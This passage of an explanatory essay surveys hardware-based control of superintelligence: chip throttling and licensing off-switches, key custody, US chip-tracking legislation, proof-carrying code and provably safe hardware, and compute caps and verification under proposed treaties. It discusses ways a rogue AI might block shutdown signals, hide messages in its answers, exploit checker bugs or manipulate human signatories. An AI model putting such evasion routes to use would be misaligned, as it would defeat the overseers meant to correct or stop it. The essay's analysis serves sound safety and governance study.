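| L2 cache responses cut to an eighth of their rate | 66% | 19% |
| Access to each core's memory cut to an eighth | 63% | 17% |

An operator would need at least two of these restrictions to slow both phases. Ma and Forzani also simulated six ordinary programs for scientific computing, graphics and similar work. The restrictions slowed these programs far less than the AI work, except that one program also slowed substantially when the cores lost access to their own memory. Switching off some of the chip's cores, by contrast, slowed nearly everything.

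The circuits are small, and they act fast. The AI work settled at its new speed after between 5,000 and 80,000 clock cycles when reading a prompt. At the A100's 1.41 billion cycles a second, even 80,000 cycles take only about 57 microseconds. (The paper puts this at about 50 milliseconds, roughly a thousand times too long.)

Throttling a model's speed by 80 per cent makes it five times slower, which is a modest restriction on a superintelligence. The model would still give the same answers, and it could make up the lost speed by using five times as many chips. Ma and Forzani argue that throttling would either gain time for an investigation or force the AI to switch to a weaker model. Gaining time is the more convincing benefit, especially if people have only a vague suspicion and wouldn't dare to stop the AI completely.

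Someone also has to trigger the throttling. Ma and Forzani leave detecting bad behaviour to others and suggest that a trusted authority could send a signed command. A signature prevents forgery, but the AI could still block the command, as it could an ordinary "off" signal. A chip that ran slowly by default would be safer. Ansari describes RAND's Offline Licensing scheme, in which a chip falls to 1 per cent of its performance when its licence expires. Blocking messages wouldn't prevent that slowdown.

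### What exists now

Ansari's review gives the best overview of how much of this is usable today. It sorts 20 mechanisms into monitoring, verification and enforcement, and grades each mechanism's readiness on a four-point scale. Some get two grades because a simple version is much closer to use than a secure one.

| Grade | Meaning | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Currently deployable | Products or working prototypes exist | Cloud billing records, rough power monitoring, inspections, suspending cloud accounts, export controls |
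| Near-term | Needs engineering but no fundamental research | Identity checks on cloud customers, chip registries, checking a chip's location with software |
| Requires R&D | Plausible, but without a working prototype | Embedded off-switches, FlexHEG, counting operations on the chip, disabling a chip remotely |
| Speculative | A concept with no clear way to build it | Requiring several parties to approve a training run cryptographically, limiting a chip's connections in its hardware |

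The deployable measures can find large data centres, show roughly what their customers are doing and cut off a customer who breaks the rules. They all depend on cooperative companies or on inspectors who know where to go. None of them would stop a hidden chip. The measures that would stop one are all still research projects, although Petrie and Aarne mention an early FlexHEG prototype that measures a chip's power use.

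Turning the research into hardware would take years. Ansari cites an estimate by Onni Aarne and two colleagues that leading chip firms would need 18 months to 4 years to develop the new chips, and another 4 years to get enough of them into use. If the firms started at the beginning of 2027, they would finish between mid-2032 and the end of 2034. Petrie and Aarne estimate 3.7 to 7.9 years for hardware built into the chip, which would mean late 2030 at the earliest. That could easily be too late, since Ma and Forzani note that leading laboratories are aiming for human-level AI within two to five years.

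### Chips already sold

These estimates also describe when the new chips would replace older ones in frontier AI development. The older chips would still exist, and a superintelligence could run on them even if developers no longer wanted them for training.

Petrie and Aarne discuss several ways to add controls to existing chips. The quickest is new firmware that makes the chip require a licence. The chip designer would have to sign it, and an attacker with physical access might get round it by disturbing the voltage while the chip checks its firmware. Engineers could also replace a server's network card with one that acts as a guarantee processor, since work spread across many servers has to pass through those cards. Seals and cameras could show whether anyone had tampered with the machines.

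These measures would be worth having in the large data centres where a superintelligence would probably first run. They would do much less about hidden chips, because somebody has to install the measures, and an owner who was hiding chips would refuse. For the next several years, built-in control would mostly cover machines that people can already find and unplug.

### Who holds the keys

Whoever signs the licences can decide which AI chips in the world may run. Petrie leaves open how the authoriser should make its decisions, but considers what happens if the key is stolen or destroyed. A thief could issue unlimited licences and defeat the off-switch completely. Destroying every copy of the key would permanently disable all the chips that depended on it. Keeping backup copies in several places protects against destruction but gives thieves more targets. Using different keys for different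 batches of chips would limit the damage in either case.

Petrie's main protection against theft is to make several independent parties sign together, and the number required matters a great deal. Suppose five governments share the power to license chips and any three can issue a licence. A superintelligence that wanted to keep running would have to win over, deceive or rob three governments, and the chips would stop only if three refused. If all five had to sign, one refusal would stop the chips. That is the safest rule against a rogue AI, but it would also let one government shut down the others' AI industries during a trade dispute. If one signature were enough, no government could shut down the chips alone, but one careless or corrupted government could keep the superintelligence running.

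No rule protects strongly against both dangers, so the choice depends on which one people fear more. The choice isn't practical yet. Ansari classes the nearest equivalent, shared cryptographic control of training runs, as speculative. There is no prototype, and nobody has settled who the signatories should be or what happens when one of them doesn't respond.

Petrie and colleagues accept that a worldwide system for controlling compute could be badly abused. One of their safeguards is a "bill of rights", a set of basic uses that a chip would always allow, even without a licence. These might include any work on a small enough group of chips, and the use of particular models that the authorities had approved as safe. This would protect universities and small businesses from an overbearing regulator. But it would also create a loophole that is hard to close, because the authorities couldn't reliably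 force an update to the basic rules. A group of chips that looks harmlessly small for training might be large enough to run a copy of a superintelligence, and a model that everyone considered safe might turn out not to be.

Another safeguard is to use FlexHEG only for reporting. Governments would gain no new power to switch off anyone's chips, but they also could not use FlexHEG to shut down a superintelligence.

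Ansari considers the political objection harder to overcome than the technical ones, because few countries would accept a foreign government having the power to turn off their computers. China has objected to much weaker measures, such as the three export controls that Congress moved to add to the annual defence bill in July 2026, which Beijing denounced as a threat to global supply chains (Chow, 2026, *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains*).

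### The chip industry and Congress

Nvidia has publicly opposed kill switches in its chips. A serious security argument supports its position, since a mechanism that can stop millions of chips is an obvious target for sabotage. Petrie's design reduces the danger but doesn't remove it. A flaw in the blocks or a long interruption in the supply of licences could halt legitimate work.

The industry also disputes whether even tracking chips is practical. The Chip Security Act, introduced in Congress in May 2025, would require exporters to be able to verify the location of advanced AI chips, mainly to stop smuggling to China. In March 2026 the Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the bill's tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". However, Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's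 Doubts* (2026) relays an interview that Representative Bill Foster, a Democrat and one of the bill's sponsors, gave to MIT Technology Review. Foster said that Nvidia's representatives had told him in private, "yeah, of course we can do this." Nvidia didn't respond to the magazine's requests for comment, and Foster, as a sponsor, has an interest in tracking being seen as feasible. His account also concerns only tracking, which is much easier than an off-switch.

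Physics supports Ansari on tracking chips. A trusted server sends the chip a message and times the signed reply. Light travels 3,000 kilometres in 10 milliseconds, so a chip that replies within that time is at most 1,500 kilometres away. The owner can delay the reply but can't make it travel faster than light. Ansari cites an estimate that a few dozen servers would be enough and would cost less than $1 million over several years. The method fails if someone extracts the chip's secret key and puts it in another device closer to the server, which is one reason to want better physical protection.

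The bill may soon become law as part of the defence bill. On 3 December 2026 Senator Tim Scott gave the last approval needed to attach it, together with two other export measures, according to Faisal's *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (2026). One of those two, the AI Overwatch Act, would ban sales to China of chips as powerful as Nvidia's Blackwell series for at least 18 months. The defence bill text released on 8 December contains all three measures, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). Both chambers still had to vote on the defence bill as of 9 December, but Congress has passed one every year for more than half a century.

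The version of the Chip Security Act that a House committee approved in March is fairly weak. It would give the Commerce Department up to a year to require a security mechanism on exported chips, and the department could choose which kind, such as signals from the chip or periodic inspections. Rehman (2026), in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, objects that owners could move smuggled chips before a periodic inspection, and argues that inspectors should come at random or at very short notice. Rehman has no legal background, but the objection is sound.

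The March version would do little towards controlling a superintelligence. It would help people locate chips, but it wouldn't require any means of stopping them. It also covers only chips sent to foreign countries or moved within them, so it wouldn't apply to data centres in the United States, where most of the world's new AI compute has gone.

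## The view that only proofs can bind a superintelligence

The designers of Petrie's blocks and of FlexHEG can explain why an attack would be hard, but they can't rule out one that they haven't thought of and a superintelligence might. *Provably Safe Systems* (Tegmark and Omohundro, 2023) therefore argues that safeguards should rest on mathematical proof. However intelligent a system becomes, it can't prove a false theorem or do something impossible, such as find two even numbers with an odd sum. If people could prove that a chip can't run without a valid licence, even a superintelligence couldn't run it without one.

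The paper's subtitle calls this "the only path to controllable AGI" (artificial general intelligence, or AI that can do most things people can). The argument for "only" starts from Gödel's completeness theorem, by which any statement true in every model of a set of axioms can be proved from those axioms. A computer has a finite number of states, so if one of its safety properties has no proof, there must be some way to violate it. A sufficiently powerful AI may find that way, and would use it if malicious.

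This shows less than it seems to, because a proof can exist without anyone being able to find it. In principle, one could prove a true property of a finite machine by checking every state. But an H100 chip has 80 gigabytes of memory, or 6.4 × 10¹¹ bits, so it has far too many possible states to check. Their number has about 190 billion digits. Failing to find a proof therefore doesn't show that a design is unsafe. Omohundro's answer is to design systems from the start so that they have short proofs. No program can correctly judge the safety of every other program, but that limit matters less under his approach, because a machine can refuse code that arrives without a proof.

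### Finding a proof and checking it

People couldn't write all the necessary proofs, so Tegmark and Omohundro want AI to find them. Nobody has to trust the AI that wrote a proof, because a simple program can check it. A formal proof is a list of steps, and the program only has to confirm that each step follows from earlier ones by a fixed rule. The checker for Metamath, a system for formal mathematics, is 300 lines of Python, and its running time grows in proportion to the length of the proof.

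Finding the proof is much harder, because the number of candidates grows exponentially with length. An AI can shorten the search by breaking a goal into parts. If a proof is 100 binary digits long, there are 2¹⁰⁰ candidates, or about 10³⁰. If the AI can split the goal into two parts that each have a 50-digit proof, and prove them separately, it has to search only 2⁵⁰ + 2⁵⁰ candidates, or about 2 × 10¹⁵.

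People would then have to trust the checker and the rule the proof is about, but they wouldn't have to understand the proof. Tegmark and Omohundro would let an AI write the code and its proof, but not the checker. They would also keep people in charge of the rule, with AI helping to notice omissions.

### From a rule to permission

*Safe Kernel Extensions Without Run-Time Checking* (Necula and Lee, 1996) described a method for applying this to software, called proof-carrying code. The owner of a machine publishes a rule, and anyone who wants to run a program there must attach a proof that the program obeys it. The machine checks the proof before running the program.

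Suppose the rule is that a program may write only to memory addresses 1000 to 1099. The program receives a number *x* from outside and does three things:

1. It takes the last six binary digits of *x* and stores them as *b*.
2. It adds 1000 to *b* to get an address, *a*.
3. It writes to address *a*.

The machine works backwards from the write at step 3, where *a* must lie between 1000 and 1099. Since *a* is 1000 + *b*, *b* must lie between 0 and 99 before step 2. And since *b* consists of the last six binary digits of *x*, proving that six binary digits always make a number between 0 and 99 would show that the program is safe.

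The proof is short. The largest six-digit binary number is 63, which is less than 99. The machine checks that each step follows from its list of accepted rules, then permits the program to run. It never has to check an address while the program runs, even if an attacker chooses *x*. If somebody changes the program to keep seven digits, the machine works out a different statement, that a seven-digit binary number never exceeds 99. Such a number can reach 127, so no valid proof exists and the machine does not run the program.

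A rule about memory can also restrict communication. Software typically operates a network card by writing to particular addresses, so a program that can't write to those addresses can't send anything through the card.

Necula and Lee tried the method on packet filters, small programs that select which network messages an application receives. The filters could read only the message and a scratch area of memory, and write only to the scratch area. Finding a proof took 5 to 10 seconds on the computers of the time, and checking it took 1 to 3 milliseconds.

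Tegmark and Omohundro extend the idea to physical machines. Provably compliant hardware is proven to meet a formal specification, such as a lock that opens only for the right key. An AI chip of this kind would run only proof-carrying code, and software would be bound by this restriction as if by a law of physics. Tegmark and Omohundro want a global standard that makes all sufficiently powerful hardware work this way, with stricter rules for riskier programs. Such a chip could also require a steady supply of short-lived tokens, much like Petrie's licences, but with a proof that it can't run without them.

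### What has changed since 2023

Tegmark and Omohundro admitted that no AI could yet verify code automatically on the scale they needed, but suspected that automated theorem proving was about to be transformed. They were right about theorem proving. Proofs and Prompts' *Human skepticism and formal verification* (2026) describes 722 articles of new mathematics that OpenAI released on 6 October 2026, which took its models about three hours each on average. About 45 per cent came with code in Lean, a language for writing proofs that a computer can check, according to Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026). Three of the articles, none of which had Lean code, have since been retracted because of a sign error.

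Mathematicians now rely on Lean to judge AI proofs of famous problems, including the Riemann hypothesis, as Gubailovsky recounts in *How Machines Learned to Prove Theorems and Changed Mathematics Forever*. Taylor (2026), in *Lean for the working mathematician*, explains how anyone who subscribes to a leading AI model can use Lean to verify their own papers.

In August 2026 one of Lean's developers published a postmortem on a soundness bug, the kind of flaw that can let a checker accept a false statement. Xena recommends further tests before anyone relies on AI-written Lean code. An AI might exploit a bug, or define a term so that the theorem it proves is easier than the one people wanted. A very short checker leaves less room for bugs, and people could require several independent checkers to agree. That would be worth the trouble, because a superintelligence that found one flaw in a shared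 checker could get any program approved.

Engineers are also using proofs in software that people depend on. Linux lets users add small programs to its kernel, the core of the operating system, if a built-in verifier judges them safe. The verifier's reasoning is rough, so it rejects many safe programs. Sun (2025), in *bpf*, proposed letting a solver outside the kernel, with more than 500,000 lines of code, find a proof. A checker inside the kernel, with about 5,000 lines, would check the proof, so the kernel wouldn't have to trust the solver. With this method, the kernel could accept 403 of 512 programs that it had previously rejected. The largest proofs, at up to 8.4 megabytes, took about three seconds to check. Even simple facts can need long proofs. In Sun's example, proving that a number which could only be 0 or −134 would never equal −136 took 715 steps.

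Amazon's formally verified Nitro Isolation Engine is closer to what confining an AI would require. It keeps virtual machines, the simulated computers that cloud customers rent, from reading or changing each other's private data. Amazon Science's *EC2’s formally verified “isolation engine” provides mathematical assurance of virtual-machine isolation* puts the model and proof at 330,000 lines, up from the 260,000 reported in December 2025 (Mulligan 2025, *Nitro Isolation Engine*). The engine is always on for customers who use Amazon's Graviton5 processors.

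The central rule is that if an observer can't tell two states of the machine apart before a step, it must still be unable to tell them apart afterwards. If it can, the step has leaked information. The rule doesn't depend on the observer's goals or intelligence, so it would also apply to an AI in one of the virtual machines, provided the model of the machine was accurate.

Amazon made the proof feasible by separating the isolation engine from the larger program that manages virtual machines, and by writing the engine in a restricted version of the Rust programming language. Even so, its engineers describe the work as "on the edge of what is possible with formal verification". Saidi writes in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine* that the verification covers the core operations for starting, running and closing down a virtual machine, and that Amazon intends to extend it to the engine's other major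 security components.

AI could speed this work up, though perhaps less than its success in mathematics suggests. Mathematicians can state the Riemann hypothesis in a line or two. *Isabelle/HOL*, an article on the proof software Amazon used, puts the whole proof for Amazon's engine at a quarter of a million lines, and much of that is specifications of the processor, the code and the security properties. Even if an AI is good at finding proofs, somebody still has to make sure that these specifications describe the right thing.

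### The proof and the physical chip

Saidi says that Amazon's proofs assume the hardware and the Rust compiler are correct. Provably compliant hardware would need a proof that the hardware is correct, and this is the weakest point in the argument. A proof applies to a description of a chip, and the physical chip may do things that the description leaves out.

Necula and Lee left the pipeline, cache, timing and interrupts out of their model of the processor because these details didn't matter for packet filters, but they can matter a lot to an attacker. In 2018 researchers disclosed Spectre, a family of attacks in which a program learns secret data from differences in how long memory takes to respond. A program can do this while obeying every rule about addresses in a model like Necula and Lee's. Engineers could add timing to the model, but a chip also draws power, gives off heat and emits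 radio waves, and any of these might carry information.

Tegmark and Omohundro acknowledge the gap. Their list of unsolved problems includes bounding how far a physical device can depart from its formal description and proving that sensors would detect every physically possible attack. They also mention a hidden capacitor that researchers designed for a chip. A rare instruction gradually charges it until it opens a back door. A proof about the original design would not reveal a capacitor added later, so people would also have to secure the factory or inspect the finished chip. In a comment on Ammann's *In response to critiques of guaranteed safe AI*, Omohundro replied to critics that proofs about software are enough only if the adversary is limited to the intended digital channels, and that protection against physical attacks needs models and proofs that go "beyond today's common practice."

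*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple et al., 2024), a later paper that Omohundro co-wrote, makes a more modest claim. It calls an AI system guaranteed safe if a verifier shows that the system satisfies a safety specification according to a model of the world. The guarantee can be an upper limit on the probability of a violation. This is more realistic, but the limit doesn't include the chance that the model is wrong. If a proof shows that a breach has at most a one-in-a-billion chance when the model is right, and engineers are 99 per cent sure that it is, the overall chance of a breach could still be as high as about 1 in 100.

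Ammann replies that a model can be useful without being exact, as long as it is sound, meaning that everything it implies about the world is true. For example, it might predict only that the temperature will stay below 50 degrees. The same approach could work for computer memory. In 2014 researchers showed that rapidly reading one row of a memory chip can flip bits in neighbouring rows, an effect called Rowhammer. A model in which memory always keeps what a program writes there is therefore wrong. A sound model could allow any bit near a rapidly read row to flip, and engineers would then have to prove that the system stayed secure even if those bits flipped.

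This is a good answer for effects that people know about. It wouldn't have helped much before 2014, when few designers had a reason to include Rowhammer in a model. A superintelligence might find many more such effects. Ammann limits the approach to AI that can't discover and exploit new physical principles by simulation. That is a big concession if the aim is to control a superintelligence, and even Rowhammer didn't require new physics.

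Ammann would also monitor the running system and switch it to a more cautious mode if it departed from the model. The software engineer Zac Hatfield-Dodds, commenting on the same article, likes the idea but notes that monitoring would be pointless if the guarantee were real. He is right that "guarantee" is too strong. The need for monitoring also weakens the claim that proof is the only path. If every system without a proof is unsafe, then provably compliant hardware is unsafe too, because its proof covers only the model.

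### Writing the rule

A checker needs a formal rule, and nobody has a formal definition of harm. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds compares proving that a DNA sequence is safe for humans to asking for a thousand years of progress in microbiology. Omohundro replies that a biosafety board could list the permitted sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the synthesis machine makes nothing else. Ammann suggests a broader rule that would forbid any virus whose proteins might help it enter a human cell. A machine can check either rule, but both would exclude some useful products, which in Ammann's case include some gene therapies.

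Controlling hardware needs much simpler rules. "Do no calculations without a valid licence" and "never release the weights unencrypted" don't mention harm. Tegmark and Omohundro make the same point about computer security, where it is easy to specify that nobody gets in without valid credentials. Some parts are also small enough to verify. Engineers might well prove that the signature checker in Petrie's off-switch never accepts a licence with an invalid signature. An attacker would then have to break the signature scheme, physically tamper with the chip or obtain the key.

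A rule for the AI running on the chip is much harder to write. Engineers might prove that a language model never writes outside its own memory, but no one knows how to specify that its answers won't persuade an operator to do something disastrous. A rule that is easy to satisfy would admit dangerous models, while a demanding one would exclude today's leading models, which are all neural networks. Tegmark and Omohundro largely accept that exclusion. They expect powerful proof-carrying programs to be mostly ordinary code, which other AI systems would extract from what neural networks had learned. They also recognise that extracting it might require an AI so capable that some researchers think it would come too late.

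Omohundro agrees that verifying today's large networks directly is unlikely to be practical, and favours a "gatekeeper" instead. The neural network could compute anything, but the gatekeeper would let a solution affect the world only if the network supplied a proof that the solution met the specification. Ammann adds a way to stop the AI from hiding messages in its solutions. If the AI must also prove that its answer is the only correct one, it can only give that answer or decline, so it can convey at most one bit.

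Most useful work doesn't have a single correct answer. If 1,024 designs were acceptable, the AI's choice among them could carry 10 bits of information, and real engineering problems have far more solutions. Ammann would allow some choice but limit how much information it could carry, though people who wanted more useful work from the AI would have to raise the limit. Hatfield-Dodds thinks verified software is worthwhile but that replacing generally capable AI with it would be uncompetitive. Ammann doesn't think the approach suits chatbots. She sees better uses in managing electrical grids and supply chains, where the science is well understood, and in securing critical infrastructure.

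### People outside the proof

Tegmark and Omohundro expect AI to be able to manipulate people through persuasion, bribery or blackmail, so they don't want small groups to control dangerous equipment. They would instead control it with provable contracts, meaning secure hardware that permits an action only when it meets a formal rule. Other contracts would govern how people could change the rules, for instance by voting.

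A proof could show that a rule changes only when five of seven officials sign, but not that the five understood what they were signing or that nobody had deceived them. Tegmark and Omohundro themselves say that technical work won't be enough if the first company to build a superintelligence can capture its government.

People may also weaken a verified system because it gets in their way, without meaning to attack it. *Kernel extension verification is untenable* (2023) describes this happening in Linux. The kernel's verifier limited what programs could do, so developers added functions that let programs reach unsafe parts of the kernel. These functions bypassed the verifier's guarantees along with its limits. A worldwide rule that kept the most profitable AI models off the best chips would give companies and governments a far stronger reason to add exceptions.

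## The view that the hardware must be limited before a superintelligence exists

Some researchers want governments to use their control of chips to prevent a superintelligence, or at least delay it, because shutdowns, built-in switches and proofs would all have to work against one that is already running. Before then, the only opponents would be human. A company or state that hides a data centre still needs builders, electricity and chips from a few known factories. Although governments have never had to restrain something much cleverer than they are, they have decades of experience in looking for what other governments hide.

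The strictest proposal comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Californian research organisation. Its draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), would have the United States and China lead a worldwide halt that might last for decades. In a shorter conference version, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) argue against waiting. Nobody can reliably predict what a model will be able to do before training it, so they want a limit well below the level that seems dangerous. They add that limits on training are no longer enough once a dangerous model exists, and that each year of delay puts more chips into the world and gives states more time to build secret facilities.

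*Keep the Future Human* (Aguirre, 2025) adds that a company will be under enormous pressure to use a system it has spent heavily on, so it is dangerous to build the system first and decide afterwards whether it is safe.

### Aguirre's two caps

Aguirre would set two limits worldwide. One caps the total computing behind any AI output at 10²⁷ operations, including training and data preparation. If another model wrote some of the training data, the computing that went into that model counts too. Otherwise, a developer could train a huge model, use it to teach a small one, and report only the small one's training.

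The other limit is meant to keep an AI system from working too quickly. It caps the system at 10²⁰ operations a second, which is about 100,000 H100 chips working together by Aguirre's rough conversion. Connected models count as one system, so a developer couldn't get around the cap by splitting a system into several.

When Aguirre published the proposal in March 2025, no model had reached the training cap. Our World in Data estimates that training GPT-6 Astra took 9.4 × 10²⁶ operations, 6 per cent below the cap, so the cap would probably stop the next generation of large models.

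To enforce the caps, the US government would first ask companies to pause any training run that might exceed the limit. Within about a year, it would require chip makers to add controls to their hardware. A cluster capable of 10¹⁸ operations a second, or about 1,000 H100s, would then need regular permission from a remote authority. Later, the United States, China and other countries that make advanced chips would set up an international agency, which would receive reports directly from the hardware and could raise or lower the caps. Aguirre thinks today's chips already have the features that a first version needs, a more optimistic view than the one in Ansari's survey.

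Aguirre admits that the caps are crude. They probably wouldn't prevent a human-level AI that could cause serious disruption, so he would add strict legal liability and licensing for systems that combine high autonomy, generality and intelligence. As chips get faster, the rules would also cover smaller and smaller clusters.

### The limits in MIRI's agreement

MIRI's cap on training is a thousand times lower than Aguirre's:

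| Training run | Rule |
|---|---|
| Up to 10²² operations | No permission needed |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ operations | The developer reports the code, data and expected size in advance, and American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve in writing |
| Above 10²⁴ operations | Not allowed, with possible exceptions for uses such as self-driving cars and medical technology |
| More than 10²³ operations of further training on an existing model | Not allowed |

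People could keep running the models they already had, but nobody could train a new general-purpose model as large as DeepSeek-V3, a Chinese model from late 2024 that took about 3 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

An Executive Council, initially just the United States and China, would govern the agreement by consensus. A technical body would track chips and update the thresholds, and either country could veto its decisions. In an emergency the head of that body could change a threshold at once, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it.

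The agreement would also ban research that makes AI training much more efficient, improves AI chips or helps developers spread training across unmonitored sites, since such progress could make the compute limit meaningless. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that restricting research is "normally a bad idea", but think it is practical here because few people have the skills. The commentary in *An International Agreement* estimates that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, few enough for governments to interview many of them and keep track of where they work.

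### Why sixteen chips

A training limit does little good if people can train in secret. MIRI would therefore require owners to declare any cluster with more computing power than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025. The rule would cover chips in one place, chips with fast connections between them, and chips that work together on one job. Large data centres could stay where they are under the same owners, with inspectors on site. Owners of small clusters might have to move their chips into a monitored building and use them remotely, as cloud customers already do.

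The number 16 is linked to the training limit of 10²⁴ operations. In a real training run, an H100 might do about 4 × 10¹⁴ useful operations a second, or 40 per cent of its maximum. Sixteen of them would do 6.4 × 10¹⁵ a second, so they would take about 1.6 × 10⁸ seconds, or five years, to reach the limit. Few people would wait that long for one model. MIRI estimates two years because it assumes that the chips use faster, less precise arithmetic and are idle less.

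The limit on further training is much easier to break. It is ten times lower, so on MIRI's assumptions an undeclared cluster of 16 chips could exceed it in about ten weeks. Someone could also link a hundred sites with 16 chips each, which could in principle reach 10²⁴ operations in about a week if slow connections between them didn't delay the work. The agreement counts linked sites as one cluster, but inspectors would have to find a hundred small sites instead of one large one.

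Governments would look for the largest clusters first:

| Size of cluster, in H100s | Time to reach 10²⁴ operations, on MIRI's assumptions | When authorities should have registered it |
|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | About 3 hours | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 28 hours | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 12 days | Day 10 |
| 100 | 117 days | Day 100 |
| 16 | 2 years | Year 2 |

If the search kept to this timetable, authorities would register most clusters before they could finish a prohibited run. The very largest could finish one within hours, but they are the easiest to find. MIRI thinks intelligence services can probably locate data centres with as few as 10,000 H100s. It is unsure about 1,000, and expects clusters of fewer than 100 H100s to be quite difficult to find. The treaty text sets a stricter deadline than the timetable, giving countries only 120 days to find every cluster.

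Inspectors would also monitor chip factories, and any factory they couldn't monitor would have to stop making AI chips. Countries outside the agreement normally couldn't buy chips from members. The Council could limit the number of new AI chips each year, so that no country could stockpile them and then leave the agreement.

### The comparison with nuclear inspection

MIRI models much of this on nuclear agreements. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) monitors more than 700 nuclear facilities, using over 1,400 cameras, 400 radiation and other sensors, and 23,000 seals. Countries that accept inspection can use nuclear material for peaceful purposes. MIRI proposes that countries could similarly keep their AI chips if they accept inspection.

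Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes two institutions modelled on nuclear governance. An International AI Agency would check that countries regulated advanced AI properly, and a Secure Chips Agreement would let only those countries import the best chips. Belfield would regulate the largest training runs instead of stopping them, and have the United States and its allies carry them out in a joint project. In one respect, chips are easier to control than nuclear equipment. Belfield notes that each kind of nuclear dual-use equipment under international export controls has between 6 and 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the AI supply chain have only one to three.

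Other differences would make chips harder to police than uranium. An inspector can measure how enriched a sample of uranium is, but a chip training a prohibited model looks the same as one answering customers' questions. The Non-Proliferation Treaty has also had failures. India, Pakistan and Israel never joined it, North Korea left it, and all four have nuclear weapons. MIRI thinks a single superintelligence could end humanity, so the agreement it proposes would have to work better than the treaty it is modeled on.

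A country that suspected a hidden site could request a challenge inspection, and the suspected country would have to let inspectors in within 24 hours of the Council's decision. But the Council decides by consensus, so the United States or China could block an inspection of its own territory. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, on which MIRI based the procedure, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the convention's council vote against it. If the two-member Council used the same rule, both members would have to object to block an inspection.

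If the Council confirmed a violation, it could demand more monitoring, make the offending country give up chips or call for sanctions. As a last resort, the agreement would permit states to sabotage or bomb facilities used to pursue superintelligence, even in countries that never signed. The attacker would have to explain its purpose publicly and stop once the threat had ended, and the Council would review whether the attack was necessary and proportionate. To leave the agreement, a country would have to give 12 months' notice and surrender or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips.

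### Six ways to check

Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, describe six largely independent layers of verification. A complete version of any layer could detect violations without the others, so a country that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. The layers differ in what they are best at catching:

| Layer | How it works | Most useful against |
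|---|---|---|
| Security features in the chip | The chip records traces of its work for inspectors to analyse | False reports, as long as nobody has altered the chip |
| Network taps | Separate devices intercept data between chips and compare it with the declared work | False reports and altered chips |
| Sensors | Power meters and similar instruments help estimate how much work the chips did | Work left out of a report, including work by altered chips |
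| Whistleblowers | Staff report violations in confidence | Hidden data centres, and any fraud that staff know about |
| Interviews | Inspectors question staff and look for inconsistencies | Hidden data centres, and any fraud that staff know about |
| National intelligence | States use informants, intercepted communications and hacking | Hidden data centres |

Finding a hidden data centre depends mainly on informants, because taps and sensors only cover chips that inspectors already know about. A secret site needs builders, technicians and researchers, and any of them might reveal it. Satellite images can help with large sites, though Baker and colleagues treat them as a less robust supplement.

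Instruments are more useful for detecting a false report. Suppose an operator reports that its 10,000 H100s spent the month running an old model for customers. Inspectors could rerun a sample of the declared work on trusted computers and check that the results match. They could also use power meters to estimate how much work the chips did in total, and undeclared work would appear as a gap between that estimate and the declared amount. Inspectors would have to account for nearly all of the work. At 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second each, the chips can do about 10²⁵ operations in 30 days, and a tenth of that is enough for a training run at MIRI's limit. With 100,000 chips, 1 per cent would be enough.

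An altered chip could produce a false record of its work. Inspectors might scan chips and compare their circuits with the approved design, but Baker and colleagues list this among the unsolved problems. Taps and sensors avoid much of the difficulty because they are separate devices, which both sides can examine before installation. An altered chip still has to exchange data and draw power, which these devices can measure.

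The study covers projects that use thousands of chips for several months, so its fairly hopeful conclusion doesn't apply to the much smaller clusters that MIRI wants to control.

### What inspectors could do now

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, find that the vast majority of the approaches they survey need years of research before they can be used. Physical inspection is the main exception. Inspectors could start visiting data centres, counting chips and installing cameras immediately if governments let them in. Scher and Thiergart argue that this access can often make up for missing technology. They also favour tracking chips from the factory over relying on searches for secret data centres, because developers are getting better at spreading one training run over many sites.

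One of their more promising technical options is to limit the connections between chips. A group of 128 chips might have fast links to each other but a very slow link to everything else. The slow link could carry a model's written answers, but not the much larger amounts of data that chips exchange when training a model together. Engineers could probably do this with minor changes to existing equipment, and inspectors wouldn't need to see anyone's code. It would suit MIRI's agreement well, since owners could keep running old models.

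Baker and colleagues also think that the methods that rely on people are the most readily available. How well these methods work depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. A violator could probably evade the technical layers until engineers make substantial progress, so an agreement signed in 2027 would depend mostly on inspectors, informers and spies. They might well discover a large secret project, but they would give much less assurance about a small one inside a military base.

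All this mainly concerns training. Checking what people do with existing models is harder. In its commentary, MIRI assumed that this wasn't urgent, because the models of August 2025 didn't seem capable enough to help much in creating a superintelligence. That assumption is hard to defend now that AI models have written hundreds of articles of new mathematics, since similar models could presumably help with AI research. Inspectors might then have to monitor what people use existing models for, and MIRI says it is unclear how difficult that would be.

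### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, expect states to restrain each other by threats. If one country comes close to building a superintelligence, its rivals have a reason to sabotage the project, because the country could lose control of the system and endanger everyone, or keep control and perhaps dominate them. They could use a cyberattack to spoil a training run or a missile to strike a data centre. A country that expects this has little to gain from trying to build a superintelligence. The paper calls this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and argues that it already describes the position of the leading AI powers.

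Deterrence has the great advantage that rivals don't have to agree on anything. Hendrycks and colleagues still recommend that states keep it stable by making clear how they would escalate, building data centres far from cities and letting rivals see what happens inside.

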